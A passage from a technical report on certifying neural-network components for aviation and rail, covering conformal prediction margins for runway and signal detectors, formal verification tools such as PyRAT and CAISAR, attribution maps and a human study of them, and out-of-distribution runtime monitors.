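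The researchers therefore also set targets for whole images, in which a missed signal counts as an error. They used conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that limits the average of any bounded penalty, such as the share of a signal's area left outside the boxes. It picks the smallest margin that keeps the average penalty below the target, where the average covers the calibration images plus one hypothetical image that failed completely. The table shows how many times wider and taller the boxes had to become for a 10% error level, with margins in pixels.

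| Target | DiffusionDet | DETR, retrained | YOLOv5m, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 90% of images, at least 75% of the signals entirely covered | 9.8 | 7.7 | 26.0 |
| On average, 90% of the signals in an image entirely covered | 3.2 | 3.4 | 13.1 |
| On average, 90% of the area of the signals covered | 1.6 | 2.2 | 12.3 |

A box 26 times as wide as a signal has no practical use. Without retraining on railway images, DETR and YOLOv5m could not reach any of these targets, because in too many images they had reported no box that a margin could enlarge. Andéol and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction cannot replace careful training. They think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reduce the risk enough, and their 10% error level is far above any limit in aviation.

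### Runways

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses PUNCC with two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, trained on the LARD images to find runways for a landing system. The detected box has to contain the whole runway, because if it cuts off two of the runway's corners, the later calculation of the aeroplane's position becomes unreliable.

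The usual accuracy measures do not check whether the predicted box contains the entire runway. The two detectors scored 96.9 and 98.1 out of 100 for average precision, which requires only that the predicted and true boxes overlap enough. When Zouzou and colleagues also required the predicted box to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to 0.8 and 1.3. Most of the boxes were nearly right but cut off a thin strip of the runway.

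Adding conformal margins averaging 7 to 12 pixels per side raised these scores to between 53 and 57, while the ordinary scores stayed above 92. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, against a coverage target of 70%, and were only 1.11 to 1.16 times as wide and high as the originals. The margins are much smaller than those for railway signals, partly because the detectors were more accurate and partly because the target was lower.

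About a quarter of the enlarged boxes still cut off part of the runway. The runway detector developed with "healthy overfitting" had an allowed failure probability of one in 10,000 approaches. A conformal guarantee at that level would require at least 9,999 calibration examples with a single margin, or 39,999 with separate margins for the four sides, but the LARD test set has only 2,315 images. Even with enough images, the margin would depend on the worst errors in the calibration set, so a few runways the detector placed badly could make every box too large to use.

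*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) extends the idea by setting separate risk limits for deciding which boxes to keep, placing them and naming the objects. In one of the settings tested, the measured risks were 1.9% for keeping boxes, 4.6% for placing them and 4.6% for naming objects, with an overall risk of 8.6%. Keeping the risks this low made the method less precise about what each object was. Across several settings, it gave an average of between 12 and 23 possible names per object, which would be of little use to a train driver.

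The runway system in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) uses a network trained to estimate its uncertainty about each point on the runway, and the researchers check these estimates against the actual errors. The system then applies a consistency check adapted from satellite navigation, where a receiver with more satellites than it needs can detect a signal that is inconsistent with the rest. The uncertainty can vary from image to image, which helps detect faults in flight. But the system doesn't use conformal prediction, so its learned estimates lack the mathematical guarantee that conformal prediction gives for any model.

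### Averages, video and changing conditions

The conformal guarantee applies to the error rate averaged over all inputs. If 1% of approaches are in fog, a component could fail on all of them, succeed on all the others, and still meet a 99% target. Mendil and colleagues show a similar effect in Australian electricity data, where prediction ranges with a 90% target repeatedly missed the true value within certain periods. A team can calibrate separately for each condition, but for a 1% error rate it then needs at least 99 examples of fog alone, and the aeroplane needs a reliable way to detect fog. A guarantee for each image would be ideal, but Pagetti notes that it would require knowledge of the input distribution.

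Frames from the same video tend to share errors, so a calibration set taken from video contains fewer independent samples than frames. Suppose a team has 100 frames from each of 100 landings, and the correlation between errors in the same landing is 0.5. By the standard formula for grouped samples, the 10,000 frames are equivalent to 10,000/(1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 198 independent ones. Andéol and colleagues spaced their frames several seconds apart for this reason. In service, however, the detector receives a continuous stream. An error rate of 1% could mean one bad frame in every hundred, which a tracking program can ignore, or one landing in a hundred in which every frame is bad. The guarantee is the same in both cases, and Andéol and colleagues regard extending it to streams of data as an open theoretical problem.

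Conditions can also change after calibration. If the airline in the fog example opens a route to a foggier airport and the share of approaches in fog rises from 1% to 5%, the error rate rises to 5%, even with the same component. For the same reason, a margin calculated from rendered images is not guaranteed to hold for images from a real camera. PUNCC includes a method that gives more weight to the calibration examples most relevant to the new conditions, but it relies on further assumptions, and the team has to know what has changed.

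Otherwise the operator can recalibrate with recent images, provided those images have correct labels. For runways this could take little work, because the formula behind the LARD labels can be used to calculate new ones if the aeroplane has recorded its position and orientation accurately. For railway signals, people would have to label the new images by hand.

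## Proving how a neural network behaves

A conformal guarantee covers the average over all inputs, so a component can meet it and still fail on every runway approach in fog. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set, however rare. The difficulty is finding a property that is worth proving and that a computer can prove in a reasonable time. Engineers can analyse a network after training, or restrict its structure beforehand so that the design guarantees the property.

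### Local robustness

Ideally, an engineer would prove that the network classifies every image correctly. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, point out that this would require a definition of the correct answer for every image, which nobody can write. Researchers therefore settle for proving local robustness, which means that no small change to a given image alters the decision.

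Let *x*₀ be the image, *N*(*x*)ᵢ the score that the network gives to class *i*, and *ε* the largest permitted change to any pixel value. The network is locally robust at *x*₀ if, for every image *x*,

‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ ≤ *ε* implies argmaxᵢ *N*(*x*)ᵢ = argmaxᵢ *N*(*x*₀)ᵢ

The left side means that no pixel value differs by more than *ε*, and "argmax" picks the class with the highest score.

Testing cannot establish this. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can go down by one grey level, stay the same or go up by one, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible images, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶. Random sampling is also a poor way to find the dangerous ones. Suppose a score is a sum in which every pixel value has a weight of the same size. Random changes mostly cancel out, typically moving the score about 55 times as far as one change would, while changes that all push the score in the same direction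 move it 3,072 times as far. A network could therefore pass millions of random tests even though an image within *ε* reverses its decision. Attack programs search for such images, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are none.

The property compares the network's answer with its answer for *x*₀, which may be wrong, so a network that reports a runway in every image is perfectly robust. It also applies only near *x*₀, so proofs for 950 of 1,000 test images cover only inputs close to those 950.

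### Carrying a range through the network

Abstract interpretation is a proof technique first developed for conventional programs. For a neural network, the tool carries a whole set of inputs through one layer at a time, representing the set by a simpler shape that is certain to contain it. If the final shape lies within the safe outputs, the property holds.

The simplest shape is a range for each number. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero:

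*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 1

The network reports a runway if *y* is positive. For *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1, *y* is 3. To prove that the decision stays the same when either input changes by up to 1, the tool starts with *x*₁ between 1 and 3 and *x*₂ between 0 and 2.

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
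| *h*₁ | 1 | 5 |
| *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 1 − 2 = −1 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| *h*₂ | 0 | 3 |
| *y* | 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 | 5 − 0 + 1 = 6 |

The result includes negative values, so the check is inconclusive, even though *y* actually ranges from 1 to 5. The lowest value in the table combines *h*₁ = 1, which requires *x*₁ to be 1, with *h*₂ = 3, which requires *x*₁ to be 3. Separate ranges don't record that both neurons depend on the same input. Lemesle and colleagues give a simpler example: if *x* lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts *x* − *x* between −2 and 2.

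A zonotope is a shape that keeps these dependencies. It writes the inputs as *x*₁ = 2 + *e*₁ and *x*₂ = 1 + *e*₂, where each *e* can be anything from −1 to 1. Sums and differences then remain exact, so *x*₁ − *x*₂ becomes 1 + *e*₁ − *e*₂. A ReLU whose input can be negative or positive has a bend in it, and the tool encloses the bend in a sloping band. If the input runs from *l* to *u*, the band has slope *u*/(*u* − *l*) and height −*ul*/(*u* − *l*). Both are 3/4 here, and a new term *e*₃ represents the position within the band:

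*h*₂ = 1.125 + 0.75*e*₁ − 0.75*e*₂ + 0.375*e*₃

*y* = 2.875 + 0.25*e*₁ + 1.75*e*₂ − 0.375*e*₃

Most of the effect of *e*₁ has cancelled out. The lowest possible value of *y* is now 0.5, which proves that the decision can't change. The range, 0.5 to 5.25, is still wider than the true one. In a large network, thousands of neurons can each add a band of this kind, and the range may become too wide to prove anything.

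The tool can also cut the inputs into smaller pieces and analyse each one separately, a technique called branch and bound. In the example, cutting the range of *x*₁ into four equal parts raises the lower limit from −1 to 0.5, even with simple ranges. Cutting five inputs into four parts each produces a manageable 1,024 pieces, but doing the same for 3,072 pixel values is impractical. For large ReLU networks, tools therefore usually divide the problem by the state of individual neurons instead.

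### Exact solvers

An exact solver finds the true answer by considering both states of each undecided neuron. In the example, only *h*₂ is undecided. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, then *y* = 2*x*₂ + 1, which is at least 1. Otherwise, *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1, which is above 3. The true minimum is therefore 1.

SMT solvers (for satisfiability modulo theories) combine a description of the network and the opposite of the desired property into one logical formula, and look for an input that satisfies it. If there is none, the property holds. Mixed-integer programming solvers treat the question as an optimisation problem, with a variable *a* for each undecided neuron that can only be 0 or 1. For a neuron with input *p* between *l* and *u*, the constraints are

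*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *p*, *h* ≤ *ua*, *h* ≤ *p* − *l*(1 − *a*)

If *a* is 1, they force *h* to equal *p*, and if *a* is 0, they force *h* to be zero.

Ten undecided neurons have 1,024 combinations of states, and 50 have about 10¹⁵. Solvers can rule out many combinations without examining each one, but sometimes too many remain. Lemesle and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a class of problems whose hardest cases take rapidly longer to solve as they grow. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that early proof attempts on networks of only 300 neurons took between seconds and days, and that some never finished.

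### PyRAT

CEA has been developing PyRAT, a tool based mainly on abstract interpretation, since 2019. PyRAT first tries random inputs and attacks, because a single counterexample is enough to disprove a property. It then propagates ranges and zonotopes together through the network, and splits the problem into smaller ones if the resulting bounds are too loose. It returns "true", "false" with a counterexample, "unknown", or "timeout". With branch and bound and unlimited time, it would prove or disprove any property it checks on a ReLU network.

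Computers round numbers, and a rounding error could invalidate a proof with a very small margin. PyRAT can allow for this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, but only on an ordinary processor. It can analyse much larger networks on a graphics processor, though without this protection. Even with careful rounding, the proof concerns the network as a mathematical function, so engineers still have to show that the proof holds once the network is installed on the aircraft's computer.

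The annual VNN-COMP competition tests all tools on the same questions, using rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. PyRAT came third in 2023 and second in 2024. In 2025 it came third of seven, with 1,228.4 points against 1,566.9 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, a tool from a mainly American group. PyRAT settled 2,092 questions in the main track, 1,074 by proof and 1,018 by counterexample, while the winner settled 2,575. The organisers recorded no wrong answers for PyRAT under their strict rule for checking counterexamples, and two under a rule that allowed small rounding differences.

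*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks PyRAT third of 13, behind α,β-CROWN, which came first again, and vibecheck. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. The PyRAT team chose a machine with a graphics processor in 2026, having used one without in 2025. An applicant who needs proofs that account for rounding would have to give up the extra speed of a graphics processor. PyRAT has also won a separate contest, the AI Safety Challenge organised by AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency, according to CEA-List's *Awards and distinctions* (2025).

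The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. PyRAT's developers entered their tool for every benchmark in both years, including the VGG-16 one, although a tool can enter a benchmark without solving all of its questions. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because some VGG-16 questions allow only one pixel to change and others allow all of them to.

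Verification of object detectors, such as those that find runways or signals, is at an earlier stage. The competition's example is a cut-down version of the YOLO detector that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A square runway image 1,024 pixels wide has nearly 390 times as many. The tool has to prove only that at least one box still reports the right object with enough confidence, while a landing system also needs the box to be in the right place.

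The competition results measure the tools and are little guide to how robust an ordinary network is. For several benchmarks, the researchers who supplied the questions removed those that a basic method could already answer. The tools can also have bugs. One benchmark consists entirely of false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find, so any tool that reports a proof of one is probably faulty. Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. This would suit certification, because the authority could then rely on a small checker instead of a large, frequently changing verifier.

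### CAISAR

CEA's other tool, CAISAR, helps engineers state a property and send it to a suitable prover. In *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), Alberti, Bobot and colleagues argue that research has concentrated on local robustness, partly because VNN-LIB, the usual format for properties, could express little else. CAISAR has a richer language, adapted from a platform for verifying conventional programs, and translates properties written in it for nine provers, including PyRAT and α,β-CROWN. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) counts CAISAR as one of two major attempts to design a better language for such properties. Companies have used CAISAR in the Confiance.ai programme, on cases that are not public.

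An engineer writes a requirement in units of distance and speed, but the network receives rescaled numbers. If somebody gets the conversion wrong, the prover may correctly prove the wrong requirement. CAISAR lets the engineer keep the original units and builds the conversion into the network that it sends to the prover.

Alberti and colleagues tried this on ten requirements for networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. PyRAT proved six when the requirements used converted numbers, and ran out of time on the other four. It proved only two when they used the original units, because the added operations slowed it down. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a specification that is easy to review and one that the prover can handle.

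The same experiment showed why it helps to have several provers. The Python version of one prover, Marabou, reported a counterexample to a requirement that the standard version had proved, a conflict that a manufacturer relying on a single tool might not have noticed. Alberti and colleagues suspect that differences in numerical precision were responsible.

CAISAR can also state properties that involve two networks, such as that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount. Engineers would want to prove this after compressing a network to fit a smaller computer. Every prover that Alberti and colleagues tried on this question ran out of time. In 2026 the competition adopted a new version of VNN-LIB that can also express such properties in a standard format, and CEA extended PyRAT to read it. The new format does not make the properties quicker to prove.

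### Limiting a network's sensitivity

Developers can avoid the search for a proof by limiting how strongly the network reacts to its input. A function *f* is 1-Lipschitz if its outputs are never further apart than its inputs:

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ ≤ ‖*x* − *x*′‖

Distance here is the ordinary straight-line kind, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

Conventional training imposes no such limit. If each of ten layers can stretch distances by a factor of three, the whole network could stretch them by a factor of up to 59,049. DEEL's open-source library deel-lip provides layers that do not stretch distances. A layer's weight matrix can stretch distances by at most its largest singular value, and a program can calculate that value and divide the matrix by it. ReLU never increases a distance, so a network that chains these layers with ReLU cannot stretch distances either.

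However, the steps can shrink distances, so after many layers the scores for different images may be almost identical. Designers therefore prefer weight matrices that preserve distances. They also replace ReLU, which discards all negative values, with a function that sorts the neurons' values within small groups and so loses none of them.

The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose the highest score exceeds the second highest by *m*. To change the decision, the two scores have to meet. The shortest way is for the higher one to fall by *m*/2 and the lower one to rise by *m*/2, which moves the list of scores a distance of

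√((*m*/2)² + (*m*/2)²) = *m*/√2

The scores cannot move further than the image did, so the image must also have moved at least *m*/√2. This distance is the certified radius, and no smaller change can alter the decision. The other classes start with lower scores, so they need at least as large a change to overtake the top class. If the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35.

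The calculation needs only the two scores, so it takes almost no time and works for a network of any size. PyRAT has to prove each case separately, normally during development, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network can supply a radius for every new image in service. A system could treat a small radius as a warning. The radius may be smaller than the true distance to the nearest image with a different answer.

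A radius of 0.35 allows less change per pixel in a larger image if the change is spread evenly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every value in a 32-by-32 colour image could change by about 1.6 grey levels out of 255, or a single value could change by about 90. In a 1,024-by-1,024 colour image, the same radius allows every value to change by only a twentieth of a grey level. Larger images may produce larger gaps between scores because the distances between images are also larger, but a manufacturer would have to measure this on its own data.

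The main drawback is lower accuracy. If two images with different correct answers are 0.6 apart, no classifier can classify both correctly with a certified radius above 0.3 for each. Developers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a radius of at least *ε*. If the network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, but only 700 of those have a large enough radius, its accuracy is 90% and its certified accuracy is 70%. Training that rewards wider gaps tends to raise certified accuracy but lower ordinary accuracy.

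Networks made robust by other methods give some idea of how much accuracy is lost. The 2025 competition included two small image classifiers trained to withstand changes of one or two grey levels. They reached 62.2% and 59.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, where ordinary networks exceed 90%. Some of the difference is due to their size, since the developers had kept them shallow and narrow so that the tools could analyse them.

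### Checking that a braking estimate gets worse with worse brakes

If a network's inputs have a physical meaning, engineers can prove requirements that are more useful than robustness. *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022), a Toulouse thesis written with Airbus and the computing laboratory IRIT, applies this to a network that estimates an aeroplane's braking distance. The network is a surrogate for another calculation, and its inputs include the condition of the aeroplane's four brakes. If a brake is in worse condition and nothing else changes, the estimated distance should not become shorter. A network trained only to be accurate on average may break this monotonic relation for some inputs.

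Vidot wanted to know how much of the input space breaks the rule. The method divides the space into cells and encodes the network for a mixed-integer programming solver. In each cell, the solver looks for a pair of inputs that breaks the rule and a pair that obeys it. If no pair breaks the rule, the cell is safe. If no pair obeys it, the whole cell counts as a failure. If the solver finds both kinds, the cell is undecided, and the program can divide it into smaller cells and check those.

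This gives two limits on the share of the space where the rule fails. The lower limit is the volume of the cells that fail completely, and the upper limit adds the undecided ones. If 930 of 1,000 equal cells are safe, 20 fail and 50 are undecided, the true share is between 2% and 7%. Cutting the undecided cells into smaller ones narrows the range.

This gives a certifier more information than a standard prover, which would return only "false" after finding one bad pair. The upper limit is a proved maximum, and the cells show where the problem is. The manufacturer could collect more training data for those conditions or use a conventional calculation there instead. Monotonicity is also a requirement that an engineer can write in one sentence and trace to a safety concern, which is rare for a trained component.

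But the share of the input space where the rule fails is not the probability that it will fail on a given flight. If the failing 2% includes the speeds and weights of most actual landings, the rule could fail on most flights. An estimate one metre too short also counts the same as one 300 metres too short. A network could even satisfy the rule everywhere and still underestimate every distance by a tenth, so the manufacturer would need separate evidence of accuracy.

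Other researchers have taken up the same kind of requirement. The 2026 competition has a new benchmark of 50 questions about monotonicity in collision-avoidance networks, averaging about 100 seconds each.

### Pixel changes and operational hazards

Critics can fairly object that local robustness protects against the wrong danger. A runway detector is far more likely to meet fog, low sun or worn markings than the worst possible combination of slight pixel changes. Even a camera movement that shifts the picture by one pixel can change values along the edge of a white marking by 200 grey levels, and a proof for changes of one grey level doesn't cover that. Alberti and colleagues partly agree. They say the field concentrates on local robustness because it still applies where nobody can write a functional specification.

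Small disturbances can still do harm, though. Sensor-like noise sharply increased the errors in the runway tests by Dario and colleagues. Vidot and colleagues see robustness as one part of showing that a component performs its intended function, because real sensors produce noise and malfunction. A proof of local robustness is also direct evidence for the stability that EASA requires, at least near the images tested. The worst case may be too strict a standard for random noise. For models that combine many voters, Vidot's thesis instead offers a statistical limit on the error averaged over the disturbances.

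Researchers have also tried to prove robustness to more realistic changes. In the competition's MetaRoom benchmark, the camera moves, and the tool must prove that the network still recognises an object in a room. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. For the runway camera in the LARD example, that rotation would shift the centre of the picture by about four thousandths of a pixel. An aeroplane on approach pitches and rolls by whole degrees, so a proof for the entire approach would need to combine an enormous number of these small ranges.

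Another method places an image generator in front of the network and proves a property of the two together. One benchmark does this for a network that steers a taxiing aeroplane from camera images. The combined network has only four inputs: the aeroplane's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The tool can then cover a range of positions instead of a range of pixel values. But the proof applies only to images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover a wet taxiway if the generator never produces one. As with any rendered dataset, the developer also has to show that the generated images resemble real ones.

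The objection is weakest for networks that don't use images. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part from 400 to 800 sensor values. Its robustness questions cover changes of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 of those values, which are closer to a real sensor fault than a change of one grey level. For networks with two to six inputs, researchers can pose questions about every state within the operating limits, as they do in a benchmark on safety checks for control systems. Collision avoidance is similar, because the network has five inputs and engineers can check it against an existing table of acceptable decisions.

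## Explaining outputs and detecting unfamiliar inputs

Test results and proofs describe a network before it enters service. In flight, the crew gets one output at a time, and nobody can tell whether that output is right from an average error rate or a proof about stored photographs. An explanation identifies the parts of the input that produced an output. A runtime monitor runs alongside the network and rejects outputs that are likely to be wrong.

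### Three people who need different explanations

An engineer looking for faults wants to know what the network relies on, such as the grass beside a runway. The engineer understands networks and has time to study them. EASA expects explanations at this stage to help developers find remaining bias and rule out unintended behaviour.

The explanation an operator needs depends on the job. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a doctor who needs the reasons behind a computer's diagnosis to decide whether to accept it. For the driver of an automated car, who has only seconds, they suggest marking the detected hazards and the planned path on the view of the road. A pilot could similarly see the detected runway outlined on the camera image.

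An accident investigator has to find the cause and work out in which other conditions the same network would fail. EASA wants applicants to record, in a memory that survives a crash, enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. Because the network's parameters no longer change, an investigator who has the recorded images can run them through the same network again. The aeroplane therefore doesn't have to produce explanations for the investigator in flight.

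### How an attribution map works

For networks that process images, the usual explanation is an attribution map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the output. The simplest kind, a saliency map, gives pixel *i* the value

*M*ᵢ = |∂*s*(*x*)/∂*xᵢ*|

where *s*(*x*) is the network's score for a class, such as "runway", and *xᵢ* is the value of the pixel. If raising a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, that pixel gets the value 0.2. A program calculates all these values in one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same technique, but to find the effect of the parameters instead of the pixels.

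The map shows only how the output responds to very small changes in the inputs. The two-input network used earlier to illustrate proofs computes *y* = 2*x*₂ + 1 whenever *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂. At *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1, the map therefore assigns 2 to *x*₂ and 0 to *x*₁, as if *x*₁ were irrelevant. But if *x*₁ falls below *x*₂, the network computes *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1, and both inputs matter equally.

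Other methods are designed to avoid such effects. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how far the score falls. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many slightly noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM uses the network's later layers, which gives a coarser map of whole regions.

*Xplique* (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022) presents DEEL's free toolbox, which puts such methods in one library with measures for comparing them. The toolbox works with TensorFlow and connects to PyTorch and scikit-learn. By the time of Fel's thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), it implemented more than 50 research papers. A common measure is deletion, in which a program removes the highest-ranked pixels first and records how quickly the network's score drops. A fast drop suggests that the map is faithful to the network, but does not show that a person can learn anything from the map.

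### Testing the maps on people

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, as part of DEEL. They asked 1,150 people recruited online to predict a model's answers, right or wrong. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most groups saw attribution maps while studying but not during the tests. One group saw no maps, and another saw maps unrelated to the model.

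The researchers set three tasks. In the first, the model used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. In the second, it distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which non-experts find very hard. The third used two species of fox that a standard image classifier often confused, and half of the examples were images it had misclassified. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that participants predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests, where guessing would give 50%.

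| Task | Without maps | With the most useful maps | Methods significantly better than no map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 82% (Grad-CAM) | Grad-CAM, Occlusion, SmoothGrad |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 85% (SmoothGrad) | Saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 60% (Saliency) | None |

Saliency maps were among the least useful methods on the husky task and among the most useful on the leaf task, so an engineer could not easily have picked the right method in advance. The deletion measure would not have helped with the choice, because some of the least useful methods had the best faithfulness scores on the two tasks where maps helped.

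Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on the foxes because they show which part of the image the network uses but not what it detects there. A highlighted ear does not reveal whether the network responded to the ear's shape or its colour. In support of this, the researchers found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. Similarly, a map that highlights the start of a runway does not show whether the network responded to the painted stripes or just to a bright patch.

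The participants were members of the public who saw only 15 training examples, and specialists with more time might do better. Still, the maps did not help participants understand why a generally accurate model fails, which was the task closest to a safety engineer's.

### Does certification need explanations?

Delseny and colleagues leave this question open. One can argue that certification is about what a component does, so if tests and proofs show that it behaves acceptably, explaining how it does so adds nothing to safety. An explanation could even do harm, since there is no established way to prove one correct, and a plausible but wrong one might reassure the authority. The white paper also mentions the view that if anyone could produce a complete causal explanation of a network, it might as well replace the network.

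The weakness of this argument is that nobody has fully verified the behaviour of an image network. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, point out that a good test score may not distinguish a network that has learned a general rule from one that exploits a coincidence in the data. The husky model exploits such a coincidence, and a map can show people that it depends on the background.

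EASA calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess" and expects to require it during development at every AI level, adjusted mainly for criticality. It says applicants should state who needs explanations, what for, and which methods will provide them. It names saliency maps as one possible method but sets no threshold for how faithful a map must be. It also treats learning assurance as a prerequisite, so applicants can't use explanations to make up for weak testing.

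The experiments support a narrower use than EASA's wording suggests. If a map shows that a detector depends on grass, the team can collect images of desert airports, test the detector again, and use the new results as evidence. A sensible-looking map is much weaker evidence that no such fault exists.

Valentin and colleagues, at Stanford University, broke down the internal values of a network that locates runway corners in LARD 2.0 images into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as "content" if it appeared about equally often in images from four generators, and as "style" if it was concentrated in images from some of them. The network's final step, which calculates the corner positions, placed 82% of its weight on content patterns.

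This is more specific than a heat map, but two things limit its value as evidence. First, when the researchers trained another version from random starting values, without the first version's general image training, it placed almost the same share of its weight on content (80%), although its median error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9. Second, the classification is indirect, so a pattern that responded to grass beside the runway would count as content if all four generators showed grass equally often.

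### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

A monitor can reject a doubtful output without explaining it. Many monitors look for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which differ from the data used for training. One well-known score, the Mahalanobis distance, works as follows:

1. The developers run the training images through the network and record the values in the last layer before the answer.
2. For each class, they calculate the average *μ* of these values. They also calculate a matrix Σ that describes how much the values vary and how far they vary together.
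3. In service, the monitor takes the values *z* for the new image and calculates *d* = √[(*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)] for each class, keeping the smallest result.
4. It rejects the output if *d* is above a threshold.

Suppose there are only two values, which vary independently. The first has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A new image gives 6 and 3. Each value is 1 above its average, but that is one standard deviation for the first and five for the second, so *d* = √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1.

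The threshold determines how cautious the monitor is. In this invented example, the network is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images.

| Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 360 of 900 |
| 4 | 70 | 30 | 90 of 900 |
| 6 | 30 | 70 | 9 of 900 |

Researchers often report a monitor's average performance over all thresholds. A good average suggests that a good threshold exists, but developers still have to find it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) studies how to find one, using 24 monitors and nine kinds of threat, including blurred images, unknown objects and deliberate attacks. Its authors are mainly at ONERA and LAAS-CNRS, a Toulouse laboratory that studies dependable systems.

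Thresholds worked best when the researchers set them using examples of the threat the monitor would later face. But developers who had such examples would normally add them to the training data, and the monitor is meant for threats they did not foresee. Adding examples of other threats to the data used to set the threshold did not reliably help. When the threat is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend using ordinary data alone and choosing the threshold that best balances the share of errors caught against the share of correct outputs kept. They conclude that published results may overstate how well monitors would perform against a new threat.

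### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

A network can give the right output for an unfamiliar image. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, also from LAAS and ONERA, argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that researchers should judge a monitor by how many of the network's errors it catches. They call an input "out of model scope" if the network gets it wrong, however familiar the input looks.

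They argue in part that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they brightened a set of test images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. There is no clear step at which the images stopped belonging to the original distribution, although the errors at each step can be counted if the images are labelled.

They then asked what a perfect OOD detector would achieve. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three of these sets contained new kinds of object, three contained altered images and three contained deliberate attacks. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 cases. Since the researchers knew where every image came from, they could simulate a detector that rejected all the unfamiliar images and no others. This detector missed every error on a familiar image. Even with new kinds of object, where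 every answer is wrong by definition, the median share of errors it caught was below 93%, and the share was lower for altered images and attacks. It also rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly.

The result could be much worse in service, where unfamiliar images are rarer than in such tests. Suppose a network makes 700 errors on 10,000 familiar images. If the test adds 10,000 images of unknown objects, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,700 errors, or 93%. With only 100 such images, it catches 100 of 800 errors, or 12.5%.

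Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on detecting unfamiliar images or on detecting the network's errors. One of the monitors, Outside-the-Box, accepts an output if the network's internal values fall within ranges seen in training. It caught 77% of errors on average, instead of 75%, when the researchers excluded misclassified training images from the calculation of those ranges.

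There is still a case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs, because a manufacturer can count errors only on labelled images it already has and so has no measured error rate for conditions it never tested. EASA asks that the system both check its inputs against the ODD and monitor whether its outputs meet the specified performance and confidence.

### Monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues applied these ideas to their LARD runway detector by combining three monitors. The first checks the aeroplane's position and tilt against the approach cone. The second measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejects images with extreme values. The third compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections, much as Outside-the-Box does. The last column below follows from their figures.

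| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected (% of all images) | Correct outputs rejected (% of all images) | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Approach cone | 4.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

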